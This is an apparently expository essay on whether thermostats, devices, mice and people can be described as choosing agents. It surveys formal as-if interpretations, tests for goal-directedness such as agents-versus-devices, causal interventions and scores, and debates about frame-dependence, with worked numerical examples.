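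The question that divided viewers of the apartment video also has no equivalent of the players' instructions. A researcher could supply one by filming an actor in some episodes where he takes a mug out of habit and others where he has to decide between two mugs he likes about equally. After each episode the actor would report which kind it was, and the researcher could check his report against how long he took and whether he looked at both mugs. American and Indian viewers would be told what the researcher meant by choosing, then mark the moments when they thought the actor chose. If both groups marked the same episodes, their earlier disagreement was probably about the meaning of "choose". If one group identified the choices reliably better, the disagreement was partly about what the actor was doing.

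## Why almost any system can be described as choosing

Most of Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a piece of cardboard as a bully. People seem similarly free to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, or that a rock wants to stay where it is. A small group of researchers has worked out mathematically how much freedom people have in describing systems this way. They study as-if agency: they ask whether a system behaves as a rational agent would, and leave open whether it is an agent in any further sense. They have found that at least one such description fits every system, and often many do. But each description has to pass a test, and the result doesn't depend on who runs it.

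### From internal states to beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with belief and leave goals aside. They consider a machine with internal states, where each input moves it to a new state, possibly at random. An interpretation of the machine has two parts. The *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for some hidden fact about the world. The *model* specifies how likely each input is, given the hidden fact.

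The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the hidden fact stays the same over time. If input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y′*, then for every hypothesis *h*:

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

Here ψ gives the probability of the hypothesis in each state, φ gives the probability of the input if the hypothesis is true, and P is the input's prior probability under the interpretation.

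The ice-cream shop could count its orders on a device with two dials that both start at 1. Each vanilla order moves the first dial up by one, and each chocolate order does the same to the second. On one interpretation, the device is estimating the share of customers who want vanilla, and it started by treating every share as equally likely. On another, it assumes the share is either 75% or 25% and is working out which.

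| Dials | Orders so far | First interpretation: chance that the next order is vanilla | Second interpretation: probability that the share is 75% | Second interpretation: chance that the next order is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 3 vanilla, 1 chocolate | 67% | 90% | 70% |
| 31 and 29 | 30 vanilla, 28 chocolate | 52% | 90% | 70% |

Both interpretations are consistent. The second uses only the difference between the dials, because each vanilla order triples the odds in favour of 75% and each chocolate order divides them by three. It therefore groups together all states of the counter that have the same difference, much as List's mapping groups physical states.

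Other interpretations fail. Suppose somebody keeps the second model but says the counter is 90% sure both when the difference is two and when it is three. Bayes' rule requires about 96% for a difference of three, so this person is wrong about the counter, however useful they find the description.

Virgo and colleagues point out that we could in principle test whether an interpretation fits by measuring how the machine changes state. But no measurement of its internal workings can show which of two fitting interpretations is correct. They leave open that the wider context could help, for example if a designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. If the shopkeeper built the counter to estimate the share of vanilla orders, its history gives us a reason to prefer the first interpretation, and that reason doesn't depend on who is looking at the counter now.

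The test does not depend on the counter's surroundings. If someone moved it to a car park and connected it to sensors for red and blue cars, the beliefs about ice cream would be false but still consistent. An exact duplicate of the counter in a world without customers would allow the same interpretations.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states stand for the same belief and the inputs carry no information. Some machines have only trivial interpretations, such as a faulty counter whose dials could jump to any position after any order. After a vanilla order, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, and since the dials could be in any position, every position has to stand for that belief.

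A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any position is as hard to interpret as one that jumps constantly, because only the possibility of a jump matters here. This standard seems too strict for real devices, which are never perfectly reliable. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar tests exist for approximate reasoning, but someone would then have to decide how much error to allow.

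### Adding actions and a goal

A counter that only records orders has nothing to choose. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard decision problem. The agent's actions can influence a hidden state of the world, the agent receives incomplete information about that state, and each combination of state and action brings some reward. Solving the problem means finding, for every belief about the hidden state, the action with the highest expected reward over time.

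A machine counts as solving such a problem if its internal states map to beliefs that change by Bayes' rule, and if in each state it produces the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Their machine stores a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 2 if the number is at least 0.1188, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine outputs 2. An input of 1 raises the number to 0.648, while an input of 2 lowers it to 0.12, which is still just above the threshold, so the machine outputs 2 again. A second input of 2 lowers it to about 0.105, so the output changes to 1.

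This describes everything that happened without mentioning beliefs or goals. But if we interpret the number as the probability that the world is in the first of Sondik's two hidden states, every change is a correct update and every output is the best action in his problem. The reward and the hidden states are part of this interpretation, since the machine never receives any reward and the hidden states don't have to exist.

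Dennett would ask whether treating the machine as an agent helps anyone predict it, while Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the interpretation is consistent with how the machine works. They assume we already know its workings in full, which they admit is a strong assumption.

### A framework for behaviour alone

In most arguments about choice, nobody knows the system's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) therefore describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025).

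Time passes in steps, and there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs. At each step the system produces an output and receives an input. The probability of each output can depend on everything that has happened so far but not on later inputs. The rule that gives these probabilities is the system's policy. Someone who knows the policy knows what the system would do after any series of inputs, not only what it has done.

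The interpreter then makes up an environment, which is the same kind of process as the system except that it receives the system's outputs and produces the system's inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. McGregor and colleagues call the environment and its signal together a teleo-environment. It specifies both what the system supposedly believes about the world and what the system is supposedly trying to achieve. The teleo-environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

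For any policy and environment, we can calculate the probability that the first success comes at step one, at step two, and so on. These probabilities add up to the probability of at least one success, so later successes don't affect the sum. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a larger sum, and the interpreter may then attribute that belief and goal to the system.

### A device that always lights A and one that flips a coin

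Suppose two devices each have two lamps, A and B, and light one lamp at every step. The first device always lights A. The second lights A or B according to a fair coin flip.

Both devices can be interpreted as agents, as every system can. The simplest way to show this uses an environment in which success never comes, which McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment. Every policy there has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore describe either device, or a thermostat or a rock, as a perfectly rational agent in a hopeless situation. This description is consistent, but it would be equally consistent with any other behaviour.

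A more informative interpretation would attribute a goal for which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. Anyone who knew that goal could work out what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the system is deterministic.

For the device that always lights A, they would construct an environment with a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as every output has been A. After the first B, success never comes again. The device and the environment act at the same moment, so a B affects only later steps. A device that always lights A will almost surely succeed eventually, because its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ. A device that lights B at the first step has one chance of success and then none, so it fails a quarter of the time. If it waits until the fifth step to light B, it fails about one time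 in a thousand. That is a small difference, but it is enough to make always lighting A the only optimal policy. (If success were certain at some step, the device could do anything afterwards without losing, and its policy would no longer be the only optimal one.)

The same construction works for every deterministic system. The environment allows success only while the system does exactly what it does anyway.

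No environment makes the coin-flipper the only optimal device. Its policy is an even mixture of two others, one that lights A first and one that lights B first, with both flipping coins after that. The mixture's success probability is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture. A similar argument applies to any policy that involves randomness.

| Attributed environment | Success probability, always A | Success probability, fair coin | Best any policy can do |
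|---|---|---|---|
| Success never comes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 chance at each step until the first B | 1 | 6/7 | 1 |
| Success comes only from lighting A first and B second | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last row shows that the interpreter's freedom has limits. The first device can't be a rational agent that wants A followed by B and understands how the lamps work, because such an agent would light B at the second step.

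Many interpretations can still fit, and they may have little in common. Older theorems in decision theory show that if a person's preferences among gambles are orderly enough, they determine how much she values each outcome, apart from simple changes such as the choice of scale. McGregor and colleagues note that no comparably simple result seems to hold in their framework, where two very different environments can single out the same behaviour.

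### Updating as if success had not yet come

An interpretation that fits a system now should also fit after the system has acted and received an input. McGregor and colleagues prove that it always does, in the sense that if a policy is optimal for an environment, what remains of the policy after one step is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update applies Bayes' rule to the actual input and output, but oddly it also assumes that success did not occur, even though the system has no access to the success signal and success may in fact have occurred.

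An everyday case shows why this makes sense. Suppose Alice posts Bob a card inviting him to a party, and he needs to receive only one message. There is a 90% chance that the post is working, so that any card she sends will arrive. Otherwise there is a strike, and only an email will reach him. She can't find out which. If she sends a second message, it should be an email, even though the post is probably working, because a second message makes a difference only if the card was lost, and in that case another card would be lost too.

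The device that always lights A can be in the same position. Suppose the environment is the one in the second row of the table until the first success, and then brings further successes only as long as every output is B. Always lighting A is still the only optimal policy, since only the first success counts. The probability of success by the end of the first step is 3/4, so an observer who updates in the ordinary way will think the environment probably now requires B. She will calculate that always lighting B from now on would bring a success with probability 15/16, compared with 13/16 for always lighting A, so the device would look irrational. If she updates as though success had not occurred, always lighting A is still the best policy.

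The interpreter can also avoid the odd rule by replacing the environment with one that is identical up to the first success but never produces a second. Every policy has the same chance of success as before, and ordinary updating now works. So whether the device "ignores the possibility that it has already succeeded" depends on which of two equally accurate descriptions the interpreter has picked, not on the lamps.

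### What changes when memory is limited

These results compare a system with every possible policy, including policies that require a perfect memory. McGregor and colleagues also consider systems that do the best they can within some limit. They use a version of a problem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which a driver on a motorway with identical exits needs to take the second one but can't remember whether she has passed any. She will leave too early if she always turns off, and miss her exit if she never does.

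The last row of the table describes the same task with lamps. A device without memory has to light A with the same probability, *p*, at every step. It succeeds if it lights A and then B, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 1/2, so the coin-flipper is the only optimal device among those without memory. A goal can therefore single out its behaviour when we compare it only with other devices without memory, although no goal could when we compared it with all policies.

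However, this interpretation fails once the device has lit A. The remaining task is to light B at once, and the coin-flipper will do so only half the time, while a device that lights B 99% of the time would nearly always succeed. The coin-flipper is therefore no longer optimal for the updated environment, even among devices without memory.

This can't happen when all policies are available. If there were a better way to continue after some point, the system could have followed its policy up to that point and then switched, so its original policy would not have been optimal. A system without memory can't do this, because it can't detect when to switch. McGregor and colleagues construct a deterministic device with limited memory that has the same problem, which shows that randomness isn't the cause.

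### What the interpreter adds

McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as an optional perspective, and they consider it a strength of their approach that many interpretations can fit the same system. The mathematics supports them, but it doesn't make choice a matter of opinion. An interpreter may pick any environment, but whether the system's policy is optimal for that environment is a fact about the policy. Only the preference for one fitting interpretation over the others could depend on an observer.

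One way to limit the possible interpretations is to require that the attributed beliefs reflect the system's real surroundings. Researchers who work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that they have extended to physical systems in general, tend to look for a single privileged belief of this kind. Biehl and Virgo object that if we derive a system's model of the world from the world itself, the two can never differ. This seems a serious drawback, since people can misunderstand how their surroundings work.

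The interpreter also supplies the options. To say that a device lights A *rather than* B, we have to count B among its possible outputs. If nobody ever wired up lamp B, the device has only one possible policy, lighting A, and that policy is uniquely optimal in every environment. The device would behave the same whether or not lamp B was wired up. We therefore can't learn from an as-if interpretation whether B was available, just as an economist can't learn from a record of purchases what the shopper could have afforded.

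An as-if interpretation also doesn't imply that the system thinks about its goal. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't distinguish the two beliefs because both describe the same state of the world.

### Does a rock run every program?

An older and more sweeping argument of this kind concerns computation. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract computer with a limited number of states. Take an automaton that switches back and forth between "on" and "off". A rock is always changing slightly, so we can call its state in the first minute "on", its state in the second "off", its state in the third "on", and continue alternating. Under these labels, the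 rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. Searle similarly claimed that, under some description, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is observer-relative, as money is.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program also determines what would happen if the input or the current state were different. Putnam's names apply only to the states the rock actually went through, not to what it would have done otherwise. Chalmers admitted that a rock with a reliable clock and a dial could meet this requirement for automata without inputs, so he added a second one. A program's states usually have parts, such as separate memory locations, and each part must correspond to a separate part of the object. Very few objects meet that condition for a word processor. He accepted that everything implements some computation, such as one with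 a single state, but not that everything implements every computation.

The as-if theorems also show only that some interpretation fits a system, not that every one does. But Chalmers's reply doesn't rule out the trivial interpretations, because they already meet his first requirement. An interpretation has to fit the system's whole policy, which covers what it would do after any possible input. Putnam gets his result by naming states after the event, whereas McGregor and colleagues invent an environment to suit the system. Requiring the description to fit more of the system's behaviour doesn't help, since the invented environment already fits all of it.

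### Simplicity and prediction

Preferring simpler interpretations does little to exclude the trivial ones, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found for reward functions. For example, we could describe a chess program as wanting to move exactly like a player who wants to win and looks six moves ahead. This is only a few words longer than "it wants to win". But it is short only because it refers to a player who wants to win, so it can't be used to show that the program's moves don't fit the pattern of such a player.

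Simplicity is more helpful when we compare an interpretation with a description that mentions no goal. "It always lights A" is already about as short as a description of the lamp can be, and adding a desire to light A only makes it longer, so simplicity gives us no reason to talk about the lamp's goals. It does give us a reason to talk about a good chess program's goals, because any description that leaves out winning is likely to be much longer.

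Predictive gain excludes the trivial interpretations more decisively. The interpreter must know the whole policy to construct the environment that suits the lamp or the chess program, which leaves her nothing to predict. If she has seen only ten of the program's games, "it wants to win" helps her predict its moves in the eleventh, but "it wants to do exactly what it does" doesn't, because she can't apply it until the program has moved.

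McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework lacks this part of Dennett's view. It identifies which beliefs and goals an interpreter may consistently attribute to a system, but not which are better or more natural. They suspect that studying agents with limited resources will provide the answer. Any measure of predictive gain must also specify what the predictor has already seen and how much she can calculate, since Nozick's Martians would gain nothing from any interpretation of the chess program.

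## Tests that try to tell agents from other systems

We can predict a chess program's moves better if we assume it wants to win, but the laws of motion already predict how a rock falls without our assuming it wants to reach the ground. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system can be described as an agent of some kind, so a test that separates the chess program from the rock has to measure more than whether such a description fits.

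### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description states which output follows each input, while an agent description states a goal from which an observer can work out the outputs. The neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is awkward to describe as a device because the description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas the agent description "It wants to win at Go" is six words long.

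The test needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a collection of possible devices and a collection of possible agents. Each possible device gives the recorded behaviour some probability. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, is D. The same average for the agents is A. If the observer starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives:

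P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. Each possible agent wants one of the balloons and takes a shortest route to it, but makes some mistakes. The table shows four of their results, converted into ordinary probabilities.

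| What the triangle did | Probability of this path for a device | Probability of this path for an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 19 quadrillion | almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 1 in 77 million | 1 in 82,000 | 99.9% |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 1 in 2 × 10³⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10³¹ | over 99.99% |
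| Moved at random for 100 steps | 1 in 3 × 10⁶¹ | 1 in 4 × 10⁶² | 8% |

Any particular path is improbable, so only the ratio between its probability for an agent and its probability for a device matters. The straight path was about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device, which makes the probability of an agent 940/941, or 99.9%. For random movement, the probability of a device is 92%, although neither kind of description predicts it well. The formula divides all the probability between the two descriptions, so a high figure for one may mean only that the other fits the movement even less well.

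In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. If the possible agents can never change their goals, this path is about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agents to change goals, because Baker and colleagues had pointed out that people often do. The same path became about 700 trillion times more probable for an agent than for a device. Only the list of possible agents differed between the two calculations.

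Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. One remedy is to include every device that a computer could simulate and give shorter programs more weight, so that the initial weights matter less as evidence accumulates. But one of those devices computes what a goal-seeker would do and does it, so an agent description can never outscore the device descriptions by much more than the length of that program. Penalising devices that need a lot of computing time removes this limit, but then everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by counting their length twice. The observed behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

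Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trace this test to the intentional stance. They take the stance to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent. Dennett would not put it that way, since he called belief perfectly objective. The test's result for a given pair of lists is also objective, because anyone who does the calculation will get the same number. It is harder to say whether anything objective favours one list over another.

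### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly counts something as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Judged only by what it does, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber who knew about the wider pipe would bring a bigger plug.

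One example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left.

1. They list the variables (the mouse's move, its final position and whether it gets the cheese) and the *mechanism* behind each, which is the rule that determines its value. The mechanism behind the move is the mouse's policy.
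2. They change one mechanism, for example by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and let the mouse learn about the change. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.7. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
3. They break the links between variables to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is. That would show that position was only a means to the cheese.

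The result is a diagram that marks each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. The same test separates the cases in the ice-cream shop. Suppose the staff swap the names of vanilla and chocolate and tell the customer. If she wants vanilla, she will now ask for "chocolate". The man with the seizure would jerk his arm in the same way whatever it was going to hit.

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat is set to 18 degrees and the room is at 16, so it turns the unit on. The room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit on. Its policy hasn't changed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained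 by reinforcement learning also usually fails the test once training ends and its policy no longer changes, but that the training process passes it.

The hardest step to specify is the one in which the system learns about the change. A person can be told, and a mouse can learn from repeated trials. The thermostat's sensor registers the fall in temperature, so in one sense the thermostat has all the information it needs. If an animal doesn't adapt, either it isn't pursuing the goal or it hasn't learned about the change, and the researchers have to judge which. Another problem is that the procedure treats agents with identical goals as one agent, for example a robot and the person it is helping.

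### Doing better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Their test requires a system's policy, an environment in which researchers can try out other policies, and a possible goal. For every level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how good it is at reaching the goal. They pick the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and then subtract how well random guessing would have predicted it:

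score = average log-probability of the system's actions under the best goal-based prediction − log(1 / number of options)

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives an 80% chance of the mouse going towards the cheese, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

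A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, and always missing the cheese by accident is as unlikely as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. The maximum possible score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a chess program's score isn't directly comparable to a mouse's.

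The test would be useless if it allowed every possible goal, because any system without randomness, such as the device that always lights lamp A, gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers limit the goals to things other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. But the score then depends on which variables the researchers measure. If they recorded only the mouse's temperature, a mouse that always found the cheese might score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system with a low score may still be highly goal-directed.

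In a simple model where only one of two settings keeps the room comfortable, a thermostat that always uses the right setting also scores 0.69. The three tests therefore give conflicting results for it.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the thermostat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Recorded behaviour, possible devices, possible agents | Probability that the system is an agent | On the borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple |
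| Kenton and colleagues | Variables and mechanisms that researchers can change | Diagram of decisions and goals | Not an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Policy, environment, possible goals | Score from 0 upwards | Maximum score |

These results are compatible. An observer can predict the thermostat's behaviour perfectly in an ordinary house by assuming it has a goal, even if a mechanical description is just as short and the thermostat would fail if connected to a cooler. People can therefore agree on all the facts about the thermostat and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

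### Four commitments

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such disagreements are unavoidable because every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. Drawing on work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, they define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that checking each condition requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work.

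The first commitment is a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. In a learning program, the agent could be the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and which policy is optimal can depend on where we draw the boundary. But moving the boundary gives us a different system. A woman with a stick has more mass than the woman alone, and we don't conclude that mass depends on a frame. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may seem different from the other commitments, and say their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

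To find the source of an action, we have to choose which causes to include. The ball and its operator are responsible when a wrecking ball moves a wall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues find the source with the test by Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on which variables are in the model. For example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out the readings, it becomes the goal. These models don't contradict each other, because each describes part of what the same designer did.

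MacDermott and colleagues found a more troubling example. In the model of the mouse, the procedure finds an agent if some of the variables are labelled "mechanism", but not if the same causal structure appears without the labels. This dependence on labels seems to be a fault in the test rather than a feature of agency itself. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose avoids the fault by not using the labels.

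The third commitment is a standard for what counts as a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees wants it to be 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everybody that it is a rock. A reward of zero is also consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle to exclude empty goals. Abel and colleagues mention simplicity, maximum entropy and usefulness, and call the choice arbitrary. They are right that behaviour alone doesn't supply the principle, but other facts may favour one. For example, the rock would do nothing differently if everybody took it for something else, which is a reason to deny that it is trying to convince anyone.

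Finally, we have to decide which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Here "adapt" has two meanings, and whether the thermostat adapts is clear once we say which one we mean.

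### From frame to observer

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but a train moves relative to the track whether or not anyone measures its speed. Similarly, a thermostat without its designers would not adapt if it were connected to a cooler, whether or not anyone draws the system's boundary to exclude them.

Frame-dependence implies observer-dependence only with another premise, such as that only an observer's interests can make one frame better than another. Abel and colleagues come close to this premise when they call the commitments arbitrary. But they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they suggest investigating them. If some principle turned out to be right, the choice of frame wouldn't be arbitrary.

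Physics has rules for converting velocities between frames, but Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the track. At everyday speeds, all frames also agree on how quickly she is approaching the front of the train. These rules are a large part of why nobody worries that velocity is a matter of opinion. For the thermostat, we can do the conversion informally, because both sides agree that the device wouldn't adapt and that its designers would. It is much less clear what a conversion would look like for goals.

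Some accounts link agency to a perspective more directly. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) define an agent as something that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Only a thing with parts can do this, so they infer that an atom could qualify under a theory that treats it as made of smaller particles, but not under one that treats it as a single unit. They call their account "eminently perspectival".

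However, an atom has parts even if a chemist finds it convenient to ignore them. The chemist's theory leaves out the structure needed to decide whether the atom is an agent, so it gives us no reason to deny that it is one. The other example is an anthill, which may be an agent at one scale while each ant is an agent at another. This doesn't make agency depend on the observer's perspective either, since the colony and the ants can all be agents at once, just as a company and its employees can all own property.

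### An objection and an alternative test

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, so that agency could not be an objective feature of anything. The train example answers the claim about objectivity, because velocity is relative to a frame and still objective. Their objection is stronger if they mean that agency would not be *intrinsic* in the way mass is. That does follow from frame-dependence, but it is a problem only for someone who already thinks agency is intrinsic.

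They propose a test of their own, based on how a system processes information:

- A Class I system turns each input directly into an output and has no memory.
- A Class II system has an internal state, so past inputs affect its response, but it always follows the same rule.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only a Class III system can be an agent, though being in Class III isn't enough. They have a good reason to look inside, which is that systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently. Leaving out random error, they write Class III as:

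R_t = T_t[I_t] and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I is the input, R is the response, T is the current rule, and G is a fixed rule that determines how T changes after each response. If we count T as part of the system's internal state, the system has a state and a fixed rule, which is the description of Class II.

Kagan and colleagues' own examples have this problem. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has received. They place an ideal memristor in Class II because its internal state changes but the equations governing it don't. Their Class III device is a memristor with two extra quantities, which adjust the strength and offset of its input. These quantities also follow fixed equations. They change measurably more slowly than the memristor's internal state, but somebody has to decide that a slow enough variable counts as part of the rule.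 That decision is the fourth commitment Abel and colleagues describe, a standard for what counts as adaptation.

The thermostat is also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean control that switches fully on or fully off. By their own definitions, even the simplest thermostat seems to belong in Class II. They say one could infer a Class I system's input from its output, apart from random error, but a thermostat being "on" doesn't show whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. Their simulated Class I thermostat switches at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it works more like a timer.

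A thermostat might turn the heating on at 17 degrees and off at 19. At 18 degrees, its output depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling, so it has a simple memory. A thermostat without this memory could still be part of a system that has memory if we draw the boundary around the whole room, because the room stays warm for a while after the heating goes off. The thermostat's class therefore depends on where we draw the boundary and what we count as state. Once we have settled both, its class is a fact about the device that people can get wrong. The test thus shows that agency could depend on how we frame the system and still be objective.

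### Better and worse frames

Some frames are unsuitable regardless of anyone's interests. Kenton and colleagues require that researchers know how to measure and change every variable, that each variable's possible values cover every outcome without overlapping, and that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. For example, "the room is below 18 degrees" and "the room is above 20 degrees" can't be two variables, because they can't both be true. These rules exclude badly built models but leave a great many frames.

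A more selective test is whether a description still predicts a system's behavior after an intervention. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this might separate true goals from spurious ones, which fit the system's behavior only in the conditions people have observed. The descriptions "it wants the room to be at 18 degrees" and "it turns the unit on below 18 degrees" make the same predictions about the thermostat until someone installs the cooler and lets it run for a while. A system that wanted warmth and could learn would then turn the unit off, but the thermostat leaves it on, so the mechanical description predicts its behavior better.

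For the customer, the corresponding descriptions are "she wants vanilla" and "she says 'vanilla' at the counter". When the staff swap the names of vanilla and chocolate and tell her, she says "chocolate", so the description that mentions a goal predicts her answer better. An observer had to think of these comparisons, but the thermostat and the customer determined the results. We still have to decide which interventions matter. For example, a customer might say "vanilla" out of habit, then remember the swap and correct herself.

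The system itself may also give a reason to prefer one boundary over another. Barzegar and colleagues summarise Barandiaran's definition as requiring that an agent *establish its own* individuality, so a boundary that an observer could draw is not enough. A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which is a reason to draw the line there even if nobody is studying the bacterium. A thermostat neither makes nor maintains its casing. This standard works less well for the blind person's stick, which its user may handle as skilfully as a hand without having grown it.

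When several frames remain, our purposes often decide between them. Someone repairing a thermostat needs to know what the device will do, so she can ignore its designers. Someone who wants to know why thermostats keep rooms comfortable has to consider the designers too. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour. Lawmakers similarly set speed limits relative to the road because they want to prevent accidents there, but their choice of frame doesn't determine how fast any particular driver is going.

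## Choosing as a process inside the agent

The thermostat left the cooler running because no part of it works out what would happen if the unit were off. Alice does work out possible outcomes when she imagines the vanilla and the chocolate and asks for the one she expects to enjoy more. If choosing is simply this process, it happens inside her whether or not Bob or a Martian interprets her, and it would happen in her duplicate too.

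### The fruit and the cliff

*Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) contrasts choice machines with machines that only map situations to actions, using rules such as "turn right when there is a cliff on the left". A choice machine compares the predicted results of several actions.

Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* illustrates this with a creature in a computer-generated world that has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. Suppose the creature values the fruit at 5, a fall at −100 and staying put at 0. It predicts the result of each move and goes right. A machine with the cliff rule would go right too. But if both received the information that the fruit was poisonous, the creature would stay put, while the other machine would still go right.

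Drescher thinks the creature still chooses, even though the program fixes everything that happens in its world. A list of numbers has only one possible total, but a calculator still has to add them up. The creature stays off the cliff partly because it predicts the fall, so the rejected option affects what happens even though the laws of that world always ruled out the fall. On this account, choice requires neither the multiple possible futures in List's view nor a gap in an observer's knowledge.

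A creature that wrongly predicts fruit still makes a choice, just as Alice does when the chocolate tub is empty. What it *has* a choice about also depends on the world, because Drescher counts an outcome only if it would follow from the action. He applies this condition even to the distant past. If physics is deterministic and he raises his hand, the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to a raised hand. He concludes that he has as much choice about that fact as about raising his hand, although he can neither change nor cause the past.

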